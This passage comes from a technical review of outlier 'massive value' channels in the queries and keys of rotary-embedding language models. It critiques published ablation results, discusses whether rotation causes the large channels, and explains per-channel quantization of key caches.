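| IMDB | 95.4 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
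| Cities | 99.4 → 88.2 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 95.0 → 74.5 | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Art | 93.5 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 68.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 92.5 → 74.9 | 81.0 → 72.0 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
| Celebrity | 95.0 → 73.0 | 92.5 → 82.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

Other replacement values had much the same effect. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell to 1.6% when the replacement was zero and 2.7% when it was a minimum, compared with 4.0% for the mean. Zero and the mean should give similar results because they are nearly the same number. In a 128-channel head where one channel is always 10 and the others average zero, the mean is 0.08. Replacing an entry in the large channel with the mean of the whole tensor would therefore reduce it from 10 to 0.08, while replacing it with the mean of its own channel would leave it unchanged.

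### Which entries the controls changed

As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries instead of the largest, and accuracy changed by less than three points on every test. Their formulas use argmax for the main intervention and argmin for the control, without absolute values, so taken literally, "largest" means most positive and "smallest" means most negative.

Overwriting the most negative values would be a strange control, because an outlier can have either sign. Multiplying a rotary pair by −1 in all of a head's queries and keys leaves every score unchanged, so nothing in the attention formula favors positive outliers over negative ones. If "smallest" meant most negative, the control would have overwritten many outliers, and the fact that it did no harm would be evidence against large entries being important.

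More plausibly, "smallest" means closest to zero, in which case the control changes almost nothing. Jin and colleagues replaced up to 20 entries per head in some runs. If a head's 128 entries follow a standard normal distribution, zeroing the 20 smallest in magnitude moves the vector by about 0.5, while zeroing a single outlier of 10 moves it by 10. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy ranged from 75% to 85% in these runs, compared with 86.6% for the intact model.

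On either reading, there is no control that changes ordinary channels by as much as the main intervention changes the outliers. Adding a random vector of length 10 to the ordinary channels would be such a control. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* provides some reassurance because zeroing 32 random channels in OLMo-2's retrieval heads barely affected recall, but that experiment altered only 30 heads.

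The results of another variant in Gemma 2-9B are hard to explain. Jin and colleagues overwrote the largest entry with a maximum, which lowered GSM8K accuracy to 14.7%, but they do not specify which maximum they used. It cannot have come from the same query or key vector, because then nothing would have changed. If it was the maximum of the whole tensor, by analogy with the mean, the corresponding control put an extreme number into every query and key. This should have added large, erratic amounts to the attention scores, yet the control's accuracy stayed at 81.4%.

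### Correcting for guesses

A model that guesses on a yes/no test gets half the answers right if the two classes are equally common. The accuracy to lose is therefore the margin above 50%. If a is the accuracy before overwriting and b the accuracy after it, the share lost is

(a − b) / (a − 50)

For Llama 3 on Cities, this is 11.2/49.4, or 23%.

| Test | Llama 3-8B | Gemma 2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
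| Cities | 23% | 47% | 34% |
| Sports | 46% | 43% | 47% |
| Art | 68% | 47% | 58% |
| Technology | 41% | 29% | 48% |
| Celebrity | 49% | 25% | 52% |

The 15 figures average 44%, so the damage to parametric tests is large. The differences between topics are less certain, because an accuracy near 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of about three points, or roughly 7% of a typical margin.

Guessing does not help on GSM8K, where Llama lost 95% of its accuracy and the other two models lost 81% each. With scores corrected for guessing, the models lost most of their ability on the contextual tests and nearly half on the parametric ones. Jin and colleagues put the parametric loss on Cities at only 15–20%.

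Factual questions also depend partly on the prompt. To answer whether Tokyo is in Japan, a model has to use both names and connect them. The altered models could still do this most of the time.

Overwriting also harms models without rotary embeddings, in which Jin and colleagues saw no concentrated massive values. Jamba-1.5-mini fell from 96.5% to 75.2% on Cities and from 72.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K. OPT-2.7B fell from 76.0% to 60.1% on Cities and from 5.0% to 2.0% on GSM8K. Jin and colleagues suggest that large values in such models blend positional and semantic information, whereas rotary embeddings separate them.

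In the corrected figures, Jamba lost 46% of its margin on Cities, almost exactly as much as Gemma 2, so moderate damage to factual answers is not specific to rotary outliers. The models with rotary embeddings collapsed on GSM8K, while Jamba lost only 31%. This difference could also arise because only one in eight of Jamba's layers uses attention, so the intervention altered a much smaller part of the model. OPT's GSM8K score was too low before the intervention for a useful comparison.

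### What the altered models wrote

Some of the contextual scores are too low to be explained by lost information alone. On AQUA, guessing among five options would give 20%, and all three altered models scored below that. On IMDB, a model that had no information from the review but still answered "Positive" or "Negative" would score about 50% on a balanced sample. The altered models scored between 2% and 11%.

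A bias toward one answer could also explain a low IMDB score if the sample were unbalanced. Jin and colleagues do not give the proportion of positive reviews, and most reviews in the printed outputs are negative. If nearly all 1,000 reviews were negative, a model that always answered "Positive" would score close to zero.

However, the printed outputs suggest that generation was broken. Gemma responded as though the user were planning to make a film. In several cases, Llama repeated what appears to be a review from the prompt, once along with the instruction to judge it. In another case, it described itself as a helpful movie critic and restated that it should answer "Negative" or "Positive", but gave neither answer.

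Qwen generated an offer to continue a story about a character named Lena, who would discuss Ingmar Bergman's films at a festival in Stockholm. One of the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues print describes a film about a Swedish drama student named Lena and mentions Bergman. If that review was the prompt, the altered model used several of its details but did not follow the instruction. The examples were selected, so they do not show how often either kind of failure occurred.

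Jin and colleagues also measured a readability rate, using human judges and GPT-4. One Qwen2-7B answer that they classify as unreadable is grammatical and readable, but useless because it doesn't give the requested verdict. It contains an objection to a disturbing premise about a man who eats women and a suggestion to discuss something else.

The perplexity results confirm that generation changed. Llama's perplexity rose from 3.2 to 10.3 on AQUA, from 4.2 to 8.4 on GSM8K and from 8.4 to 112.6 on IMDB, while the controls stayed close to the original values. Perplexity in Gemma and Qwen rose by factors between 1.7 and 4.4. Each output in the printed examples has its own perplexity, so the figures appear to measure how predictable the generated text is, not how well the model predicts human writing. Jin and colleagues report no perplexity for the parametric tests, and those figures would be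 needed to show that the damage is selective.

In Gemma's output on IMDB, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.81 to 0.09, a sign of heavy repetition. On GSM8K, Gemma's output became slightly more varied, although its accuracy collapsed there too.

### Short prompts and long answers

The tests differ in length as well as in the knowledge they need. A Cities prompt contains one short statement and needs only a one-word answer. An IMDB review can be hundreds of words long. GSM8K problems are short, but each takes two to eight steps to solve, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

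A crude calculation shows that equal damage per step could produce most of the contrast between the parametric tests and GSM8K. Llama kept 55% of its margin on the parametric tests, averaged over the five sets. If each step of a GSM8K solution also had a 55% chance of surviving the intervention, five steps in a row would survive with a probability of 0.55⁵, or 5%, which is the share of its GSM8K accuracy that Llama kept. The same calculation matches Gemma's GSM8K result at about 3.5 steps and Qwen's at 2.6.

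The passkey results have a similar ambiguity because the model must copy the entire number correctly. A model that got each digit right two-thirds of the time would reproduce 9% of six-digit numbers, 0.8% of twelve-digit numbers and almost no numbers longer than that. Llama and Qwen both scored 9% on six-digit numbers, 0% and 1% respectively on twelve-digit numbers, and zero on longer ones. These scores are compatible with a model that still retrieves much of the number, since guessing would get only one digit in ten right. Jin and colleagues report that a model may give no response after they eliminate all massive values, so the accuracy per digit could also be much lower.

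Overwriting only during prefill may put long answers at an extra disadvantage. The first token of an answer comes from prefill, when both queries and keys are altered. Every later token has an intact query. If the cache stores the altered keys, attention compares that query with altered keys from the prompt and intact keys from the answer so far.

In Jonasson's Phi-1 example, the large pair lowers the dot product of an ordinary query and key by about 35 at distance zero. If overwriting removed this term from the prompt's keys, their scores would rise by 35/8, or about 4.4, relative to those of newly generated tokens. The relative weight of prompt tokens would increase by a factor of about 80, so the head would attend little to the text the model had just produced. This would be a problem for a worked solution but not for a one-word answer.

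One contextual test is closer in format to the parametric ones. It gives two inequalities, such as A > B and B > C, and offers three options for the relation between A and C. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77% to 3% and Mistral-7B from 59% to 12%. These results support Jin and colleagues' account, because the prompt and the required answer are both short. But guessing would score 33%, so the models again seem to have stopped choosing among the options. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers would measure what it knows even when it generates something else.

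### A false premise about cities

Jin and colleagues also tested what happens when the two kinds of knowledge conflict by adding a false premise to questions from Cities. For example, they told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Before overwriting, Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the real-world answer about half the time. After overwriting, both gave it clearly more than 50% of the time. Jin and colleagues infer that the altered models could not process the false premise and relied instead on knowledge stored in their weights.

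This is their best evidence for a selective effect, because broken generation alone probably would not raise accuracy. They describe the intact models' 50% accuracy as random guessing, but it could also come from following the premise. If every premise moves the city to a country other than the one in the question, a model that follows the premise will always answer no. It will then be right only about the false statements, which gives 50% accuracy if the classes are balanced. Separate accuracies for true and false statements would distinguish between these explanations.

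If the intact models did answer according to the premise, the improvement means that overwriting reduced the influence of that earlier sentence. The altered models could still use the city and the country in the final question to answer it. This could happen if a head's content channels had disappeared, or if its attention had become too diffuse to pick out the premise.

### AWQ, SmoothQuant and GPTQ

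Jin and colleagues also compared three quantization methods on Llama 3-8B. GPTQ kept only about 75% of the original accuracy on GSM8K and AQUA but did well on Cities, Sports and Celebrity. AWQ and SmoothQuant did well on all five benchmarks. Jin and colleagues argue that GPTQ lost accuracy because, unlike the other two methods, it does not protect massive values.

The three methods do not treat queries and keys separately. GPTQ and AWQ round the model's weights and leave its activations, including queries and keys, at their usual precision. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for the inputs a layer typically receives. SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations, after scaling down large activation channels and scaling up the corresponding weights to compensate. AWQ and SmoothQuant mainly use the large channels in a layer's input to guide their scaling, not the outlier channels of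 queries and keys.

All three methods also alter the matrices that produce values and most of the model's other matrices, so GPTQ's errors on GSM8K could come from any of these. Precision may differ too, since SmoothQuant normally uses 8 bits while GPTQ and AWQ often round weights to 4, and Jin and colleagues do not report the bit widths in their comparison. GSM8K also needs long answers, so small errors anywhere in the model would probably lower accuracy more on GSM8K than on Cities. A more informative experiment would leave the weights unchanged, round only the queries and keys, and compare accuracy when the outlier channels are kept at full precision with accuracy when they are rounded too.

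### Losing an offset instead of content

Jin and colleagues interpret the collapse as evidence that large low-frequency channels hold rich semantic content. Removing a shared offset could also cause a similar collapse, because the offset keeps the scores of ordinary keys below the attention sink's score.

The apostrophe head Barbero and colleagues described in Gemma 7B shows how this could happen. In its pair 118, an ordinary token's query is about (−4.1, 11.3) and its key about (11.2, −3.5). Suppose 11.3 and 11.2 are the largest entries in their vectors, and overwriting sets both to zero. The ordinary query becomes (−4.1, 0) and the ordinary key (0, −3.5), so their product is zero. If the start marker's key stays at about (−2.5, 1.3), its product with the altered query is +10.3.

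| | Before overwriting | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Product with an ordinary key | −85.5 | 0 |
| Product with the start marker's key | +24.9 | +10.3 |
| Start marker's lead after division by 16 | 6.9 | 0.64 |
| Start marker's weight relative to an ordinary token | about 1,000 | 1.9 |
| Start marker's share among 100 ordinary tokens | 91% | 2% |

The calculation covers one pair in one head and ignores the rest of the score. Within that pair, overwriting one entry in each vector almost eliminates the sink, even though the pair carried no information for telling ordinary tokens apart.

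Wertheimer and colleagues found that when a relevant key gains attention weight, that weight normally comes from the sink. Without the sink, the weight would start out spread over ordinary tokens, and the head would add a mixture of their values to every position. The mixture would include many irrelevant tokens in a long review or passkey prompt, but few in a statement about a city. Sinks are not protected from overwriting, because it removes the low scores of the other keys. The sinks that Kiya and colleagues tested largely survived a different change, to the rotation of the first key.

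The offset explanation also has difficulties. If most heads lost their attention sinks, factual answers should also suffer badly, but Llama still got 88% of Cities right. Models also failed GSM8K and the inequality test on short prompts, where dilution should be limited. Long answers and ignored instructions may account for these failures, but the published scores don't establish that. Both explanations predict a collapse when a large entry becomes zero.

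### Replacing each channel with its own mean

A better test would remove the shared and variable parts of an outlier channel separately. For an outlier channel c in head j, let μ(j, c) be the average of its unrotated entry over ordinary tokens. Replacing every entry with μ(j, c) removes the differences between tokens but keeps the shared offset. Subtracting μ(j, c) from every entry instead removes the offset and keeps the differences. In both cases, the model would then rotate the altered vectors as usual.

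| Change to the outlier channel | If its content matters | If its offset matters |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| Set to its own mean | Performance falls | Performance holds |
| Subtract its own mean | Performance holds | Performance falls |

If the channel serves both purposes, all three changes should do harm.

The replacement has to come before rotation, because a mean taken afterwards would partly average out the offset in faster-rotating pairs. Sink tokens should keep their original entries, since giving them the offset of ordinary keys could destroy the sink. The change should also apply during both prefill and generation, so that no query is scored against a mix of altered and intact keys.

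It is easier to find a control that moves the vector the same distance when outlier channels are set to their means than when they are set to zero. If an outlier channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, setting it to zero typically moves the vector by about 10, but setting it to its mean moves the vector by about 2. Setting four ordinary channels, each with a standard deviation of 1, to their means would also move the vector by about 2.

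*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats an experiment that sets the massive activations in the residual stream either to zero or to their mean. If the model performs well with the mean but not with zero, the activations work like fixed biases. In the original experiment on Llama-2-7B, zeroing a few of them made perplexity infinite, while setting them to their means left it at 5.47 on WikiText, the same as in the intact model. Severe damage from zeroing is therefore not evidence that large entries carry information about the input. Outlier channels in keys are large on most tokens, so their values may vary more than massive activations do.

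Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, come closer to the opposite test, which removes the shared part. Their method divides each head's query-key interaction into directions, scores each direction by its strength and by how much tokens vary along it, and drops the lowest-scoring ones. It can therefore drop a strong direction if tokens vary little along it. They argue that under rotary embeddings, dropping a direction along which tokens do not vary removes at most a positional bias. In Llama-2-7B, truncating layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 45.3% to 44.7%. Truncating layers 4 to 7 raised perplexity to 8.11 and lowered accuracy to 40.9%.

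The small loss in layers 8 to 11 suggests that some nearly constant directions are unnecessary, but it does not identify outlier channels. The score also approaches zero when queries are constant and keys vary, and such a direction does affect which tokens receive attention. The formula for the new weights places the retained directions in new coordinates, so rotary embedding would rotate them at different speeds even if the method removed nothing. This makes it hard to separate the effect of removing an offset from the effect of changing the rotation.

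*TriAttention* uses mean queries while a model runs, but only to decide which keys to delete from the cache. It scores each key by its product with the head's mean query at a range of future distances, and adds a term for vector length. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, a model scored 68.4% with only 1,024 tokens in the cache and 69.6% with full attention. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 32.9% with a limited cache and 40.8% with a full one. The mean query is a useful guide to which keys a model can do without. However, the remaining keys and the actual queries still vary from token to token, so these results don't measure how well the model would work without that variation.

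*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces every head's attention output at the current position with an average-based estimate and measures how much the prediction loss rises. Because this changes the output of whole heads, it cannot isolate the effect of an outlier channel in the queries or keys.

Prediction loss would also be inadequate for the separating test. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), reducing distant keys to the identity of their tokens barely changed the loss, but the models could no longer retrieve planted facts. Retrieval also failed on all 16 documents, in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, when synthesized keys had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the real ones. Keys that share a large offset are already nearly parallel, so a replacement can have a high cosine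 similarity to the original and still lack the small difference that retrieval depends on.

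## Whether rotary embeddings cause the large channels

Jin and colleagues conclude that rotary embeddings cause the concentrated massive values, mainly because they found these values in every rotary model they examined and in none of the non-rotary models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba). But the two groups of models differ in many ways besides rotation. Rotation could also determine which channels have large values without causing the large values themselves.

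### Released models with and without rotation

GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT use learned position vectors, while Jamba has no position embedding and few attention layers. Most of the rotary models are newer and were trained on far more text, so they differ from the non-rotary models in amount of training as well as in rotation.

The evidence on models without rotation is also more limited than the list suggests. Jin and colleagues list OPT in all sizes but describe tests of only two, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Their map of Jamba shows two attention heads, too few to establish whether stripes line up across many heads.

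GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX are the closest to a matched pair. EleutherAI trained both on the same dataset, and Jin and colleagues describe rotary embeddings as the only difference between them. The table compares the largest GPT-Neo with the GPT-NeoX model that Jin and colleagues cite.

| | GPT-Neo | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.7 billion | 20 billion |
| Position | Learned vectors at the input | Rotation of 25% of each head's channels |
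| Attention range | Full context and 256-token windows, in alternate layers | Full context in every layer |
| Learned bias on queries and keys | No | Yes |
| Division of scores by √d | No | Yes |
| Attention and feed-forward steps | One after the other | In parallel |

The biases matter most here because large key biases produce outlier channels in some Qwen models. They can't explain the whole contrast, since GPT-2 and OPT also have key biases but do not show the pattern. Even so, comparing the pair does not isolate the effect of rotation.

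### Why channel numbers mean something only with rotation

A stronger argument for a causal role comes from the positions of the large channels. Suppose a head without rotation multiplies every key by an invertible matrix A and every query by the inverse of A's transpose. The scores do not change:

(A^(−T) q) · (A k) = q · k

The model can absorb A into its learned query and key matrices. In a head with 128 channels, A has 16,384 free entries, so training could reach the same attention pattern through many different query and key matrices. The attention formula doesn't link channel 50 in one head to channel 50 in the next, or to channel 114 in the same head.

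With rotation, the scores stay the same at every distance only if A commutes with the rotation. A can then only rotate and rescale each rotary pair separately, which leaves two free parameters per pair, or 128 in all. Channels with the same index now rotate at the same speed in every head, and the two channels of a pair rotate together.

Without rotation, it is therefore hard to explain why Jin and colleagues found stripes at similar channel numbers across heads, in two mirrored clusters. The absence of stripes in the values is also consistent with rotation as the cause. A head can transform its values by any invertible matrix A and undo the change in its output matrix, so the basis for the value channels is arbitrary even in a rotary model.

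The same argument weakens the comparison with OPT and GPT-2, because a large shared offset in an unrotated head can point in any direction. Suppose every key channel has a standard deviation of 1, and all keys share an offset of length 10. If the offset lies along one channel, that channel's norm is 9.4 times the head's average, well above the threshold of five, and it appears as a stripe on a map of channels. If the offset spreads evenly over 128 channels, it adds 0.88 to each, all the norms are equal, and the head has no massive values and no stripe. The share of squared length in the first singular direction, r_1, is 44% in both cases.

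Training depends somewhat on the choice of channels because common optimizers adjust the step size for each weight separately, so some unrotated heads may develop large individual channels. But a fair comparison of rotary and other models would measure r_1, or the length of the mean key, as well as counting stripes.

### Where the model stores the size

The large channels that Jin and colleagues found are present before rotation, and rotation has no trainable parameters. If rotation causes them, it must do so by affecting the weights the model learns during training.

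A key channel can become large in three ways. Its row in the key matrix can be large, the model can add a large bias to it, or QK normalization can multiply it by a large weight. QK normalization, which only some models use, rescales each query and key to a standard size and then multiplies each channel by a learned weight.

*VAR-Q* (2026), a study of models that generate images and video piece by piece, estimates how much these weights explain the large channels. It ranks channels by the size of their rows in the key matrix and compares the top 1% with the 1% of key channels that are largest when the model runs. The two sets overlap by 35% to 42%, compared with 1% by chance. Adding the normalization weights and then the rotation raises the overlap to between 55% and 63%. Rotation can raise the overlap only by moving length between the two channels of a pair.

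Many of the large key channels in these models also persist across inputs. Of the key channels that were outliers for one prompt, 53% to 62% were outliers for all ten prompts tested, compared with 7% to 14% for value channels. The weights therefore account for much of the pattern in keys, but a considerable part depends on the input.

### Channel 51 in Qwen3-8B

Dong and colleagues traced one outlier in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. The key matrix produces a value of about 1.08 in channel 51. QK normalization then divides the key by its root-mean-square size, which is small, and multiplies channel 51 by a learned weight of about 34, raising the value to about 155.

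The weight is about 12 times the channel's average over the model's 36 layers. Dong and colleagues attribute the outlier to the normalization step and describe the value before it as normal, but by their numbers the channel was already unusually large for its head. Dividing 155 by 34 gives 4.6, so channel 51 was 4.6 times the root-mean-square size of the key before the weight was applied. It held about 16% of the key's squared length, compared with 0.8% for an average channel. Both the key matrix and the learned weight therefore contribute to the outlier.

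All key heads in a Qwen3 layer share the same normalization weights, so one large weight puts a stripe at the same channel in every head. The alignment in this layer therefore does not depend on rotation. Shared normalization weights can't explain why the stripes also line up in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which have no QK normalization and use a separate key matrix for each key head.

The rotation speed of channel 51 fits the rotary account. With the model's rotary base of 1,000,000, its pair needs about 380,000 tokens for a full turn, more than 11 times a context of 32,768 tokens, so it is a partial-cycle pair. But a single case is weak evidence. At that context length, 24 of the head's 64 pairs are partial-cycle pairs, so an outlier placed at random would have a 38% chance of landing in one.

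Dong and colleagues also infer from the fixed weight that the outlier is identical for every token, but the normalized entry that the weight multiplies still depends on the token. With a weight of 34, if that entry varied between 4 and 5, the key channel would vary between 136 and 170. The weight multiplies the shared offset and the variation around it by the same factor, so its size does not show which of the two attention uses.

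### Key biases in Qwen2.5

A bias is different because it really is the same for every token. Qwen2.5 computes each key as

k_j = W x_j + β

where x_j is the token's vector, W the key matrix and β the learned bias. The bias is a shared offset by construction. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports key biases as large as 402 in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reasoning models that DeepSeek built from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions inherited these biases, along with extreme outlier channels in their cached keys.

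*Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) likewise finds that the bias dominates the length of Qwen2.5's keys. Llama has no key bias, so its offset must come from the key matrix acting on a component that the token vectors share, such as the one Cheng and colleagues found in Llama 3's embeddings.

Key biases also provide the clearest reason to think that rotation is necessary for at least some outliers. In a head without rotation, a key bias β adds the same constant, q_m · β, to every score for the query at position m. Softmax cancels this constant, so β doesn't affect the model's output and its gradient is zero. Apart from rounding errors, β therefore keeps its starting value, usually at or near zero, unless weight decay shrinks it.

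With rotation, the key bias β adds the term q_m · R_(j−m) β to the attention score. This term varies with the distance between query and key, so training can change β. A standard head without rotation could not learn a key bias of 402.

Unlike key biases, query biases can influence attention with or without rotation, because their product with a key varies from key to key. This fits the finding that attention sinks in GPT-2 depend on a learned query bias.

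### What rotation changes during training

The argument about biases extends to the key matrix. If all token vectors had the same component in some direction, a head without rotation would get no gradient for how its key matrix treats that component. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, proved the extreme case, where a text consists of one repeated token. A model without position embeddings then spreads attention evenly, and its query and key matrices get no gradient. In a rotary head, attention to the same text can vary with distance, and training can strengthen that variation.

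New models start out close to this extreme because their initial token vectors are small and nearly alike. Gelberg and colleagues proved that, without position embeddings, such models can develop preferences for certain positions only slowly. They also measured the gradients toward two simple patterns, attending to the current token and attending to the previous one, in untrained models. The gradients were larger with rotation, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. With rotation, a model can thus use what its keys have in common as soon as training starts.

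This shows that training can enlarge a shared offset, but it doesn't explain why the largest offsets are in slow pairs. Jin and colleagues suggest that slow pairs carry little information about position and therefore come to carry semantic content. Another possible reason is that a slow pair needs large values to make attention vary with distance at all.

For example, suppose a head in Llama-2-7B has to lower a token's score by 2, after division by √128, when the token is 4,096 positions back, using one pair whose query and key start out aligned. Pair 55 turns by 1.50 radians over that distance and loses 93% of its contribution, so the query and key each need a length of about 5. Pair 63 turns by only 0.47 radians and loses 11%, so they each need a length of about 14. A much faster pair could make the same reduction with shorter vectors, but its contribution would rise again within the context.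 Under this account, large channels would be more likely in the partial-cycle pairs just past the threshold than in the very slowest pairs, which fits the jump in size that Jonasson found just past the threshold in Phi-1.

### Removing rotation from a trained model

Gelberg and colleagues argue that position embeddings help a model train but are unnecessary afterwards. Their method, DroPE, removes the rotation from every layer of a trained model and briefly continues training at the original context length. They first tested it in models with half a billion parameters, all trained on 16 billion tokens. The model that used rotation for only the first 14 billion tokens matched the perplexity of one that used it throughout, and did better than one that never used it.

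They also applied DroPE to Llama-2-7B, training it on 20 billion more tokens, at most 1% of what it had already been trained on. Its average score on three long-text tasks was 26.1, compared with 21.9 for the best method that kept the rotation and rescaled its speeds. A smaller model, with 360 million parameters, retrieved facts planted in long texts 75% of the time without rotation and 48% with the best rescaling method. Models evidently don't need rotating slow pairs to use information from the context, at least after some retraining.

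An informal experiment in 2026 compared the large channels in the two versions of Llama-2-7B. It counted massive values in the unrotated queries, keys and values of all 1,024 heads on ten short texts, using the fivefold threshold. It then zeroed the massive query and key channels and measured perplexity. A separate test replaced the largest channel in each head with a mean and measured accuracy on four tasks. Arrows point from the value before the replacement to the value after it.

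| Measurement | With rotation | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|
| Massive values in queries | 1,476 | 901 |
| Massive values in keys | 1,497 | 1,332 |
| Massive values in values | 174 | 177 |
| Perplexity, intact | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| Perplexity, massive channels zeroed | 1,508 | 22.7 |
| Perplexity, random channels zeroed | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| Cities | 89.5% → 57.5% | 79.0% → 88.5% |
| Sports | 60% → 52% | 73% → 67% |
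| IMDB | 44% → 5% | 30% → 15% |
| Passkey | 100% → 0% | 60% → 60% |

After rotation was removed, massive values fell by 39% in queries but only 11% in keys, so most large key channels persisted. Rotation may still have helped create them. Without rotation, an offset shared by all keys doesn't change the softmax output, so further training does little to remove it. A shared offset in the queries still affects attention, and training may need to reduce it, which would explain why queries changed more than keys. A key offset that the sink lacks also remains useful without rotation, since it can still keep the attention scores of ordinary keys below the sink's.

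The perplexity results show that the original model depends more on its large channels than the DroPE model does. The experimenter calculated an 82-fold difference from the percentage increases in perplexity, but perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so it exaggerates large differences. The loss rose by 7.1 in the original model and by 2.7 in the DroPE model, a ratio of 2.6. The experimenter also zeroed a quarter fewer channels in the DroPE model. That model's perplexity still rose severely, from 1.49 to 22.7, so it does use the large channels that remain after DroPE.

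The two versions differ most clearly on passkey retrieval. If the largest channels held the content that retrieval needs, and DroPE had not changed this, overwriting them should have hurt both versions. The DroPE version's score stayed at 60%, which is consistent with the channels holding an offset that matters only while the pairs rotate. It is equally consistent with the model having moved the content to other channels during its further training.

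### How much the DroPE comparison can show

The experiment covers one pair of models and only 20 passkey trials. Twelve correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 78%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss in the DroPE model.

The intact models' perplexities are also suspiciously low. A perplexity of 1.30 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 77% on average, whereas Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText is 5.47. The test texts included passages from *Moby Dick*, *A Tale of Two Cities* and *The Hobbit*, which the model may have memorized. The results may therefore reflect damage to the recall of memorized text more than to ordinary prediction.

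The task scores raise similar doubts. On IMDB, both intact models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced sample, so that test is a poor measure of how well they understood the reviews. The experimenter concluded that the rotary model lost much less of its factual knowledge (25%) than of its ability to use context (94%). After correction for guessing, however, the rotary model lost 81% of its margin over guessing on Cities and 80% on Sports. These figures do not support the selective effect that Jin and colleagues reported. Zeroing random channels is a weak control here too, because it changes the queries and keys much less than zeroing the largest channels does.

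Finally, the DroPE model was trained on an additional 20 billion tokens as well as having its rotation removed. A control would give the original model the same additional training with the rotation left on. Counting massive values at several points during both runs would show whether the count changes at once, falls gradually or settles at a new level.

### What a matched training run would show

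A direct test would be to train two language models with the same design, data and random starting weights, one with rotation and one without. Besides counting massive values, the test should measure the length of the mean key and r_1, which do not depend on how the head arranges its channels. A count alone could miss a large offset in an unrotated head, because the head can spread the offset over many channels.

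| Result in the model without rotation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No stripes, and only a small shared offset | Rotation causes the large offset |
| No stripes, but an equally large shared offset | Rotation only lines the offset up with particular channels |
| Large channels at different numbers in each head | Rotation determines which channels are large, but not that some are |
| The same stripes as with rotation | Rotation is not the cause |

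Suitable models already exist. Khan and colleagues trained models based on the Llama and Pythia designs with different shares of rotated channels, including none. Gelberg and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter models with and without rotation. Both groups compared loss and task performance, but no one appears to have published channel sizes for a matched pair of language models.

The closest published result is from Chiang and Yogatama, who trained a toy retrieval head with and without rotation. Its fastest channels stayed small only with rotation. Nothing else differed, so this is causal evidence that rotation shifts magnitude from fast channels to slow ones.

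However, the toy head's channels grew gradually larger from the fast-rotating to the slow-rotating ones, and none stood far above its neighbors. A rotary offset feature would not have helped with this task. Position carried no information, so there was no benefit to a score that falls with distance, and every query had a matching value to retrieve, so the head did not need a sink.

Models that rotate only some channels allow another test without new training. GPT-NeoX rotates a quarter of each head's channels, so its rotated and unrotated channels share the same data, layers and optimizer. If rotation causes large channels, they should be concentrated in the rotated quarter, mostly in its slow pairs. Jin and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX has massive values, but not whether they are in the rotated or unrotated channels. Locating the large channels in Barbero and colleagues' models, whose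 slowest pairs do not rotate at all, would show whether large channels require slow rotation or can also occur without rotation.

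## Why key caches are quantized channel by channel

A model's key-value cache grows with every token the model processes. For each token, the original LLaMA-7B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for 32 heads in each of 32 layers, which takes half a megabyte at 2 bytes per number. At 131,072 tokens, the cache fills 64 GB, about five times the size of the model's weights, according to estimates in *KVQuant* (2024). Storing each number in 2 or 3 bits instead of 16 saves most of this memory, but such coarse rounding works well only if the numbers that share a scale are close to one another. In keys, the numbers in a single channel across tokens are much closer to one another than the numbers in a single token across channels.

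### Scale and zero point

Uniform quantization with B bits replaces every number in a group with one of 2^B evenly spaced levels. The lowest level is the zero point z, and the distance between levels is the scale s, also called the step:

z = min(x), s = (max(x) − min(x)) / (2^B − 1)

The cache stores the integer c = round((x − z)/s), and the model recovers x′ = c·s + z. The error is at most half the step size s. Two bits give four levels, so s is a third of the group's range.

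The table shows three invented keys with an outlier in the first of four channels, before and after 2-bit rounding.

| Token | Original key | Grouped by token | Grouped by channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1) | (10.2, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | (10.20, 0.40, −0.30, 0.07) |
| B | (9.8, −0.3, 0.5, −0.4) | (9.8, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4) | (9.80, −0.30, 0.50, −0.40) |
| C | (10.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3) | (10.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (10.07, 0.17, −0.03, 0.30) |

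With one scale per token, the outlier channel widens each token's range to more than 10, so the quantization steps are 3.4 or 3.5 and the values in the three small channels all round to the token's minimum. With one scale per channel, the steps are 0.13, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.23, and no entry is off by more than 0.07.

Losing these differences changes the attention weights. For a query of (1, 2, −2, 2), again leaving out the division by √d, the original keys give A, B and C weights of 0.66, 0.01 and 0.33. Rounding by channel changes each weight by less than 0.01. Rounding by token changes them to 0.34, 0.19 and 0.47, so C gets more weight than A.

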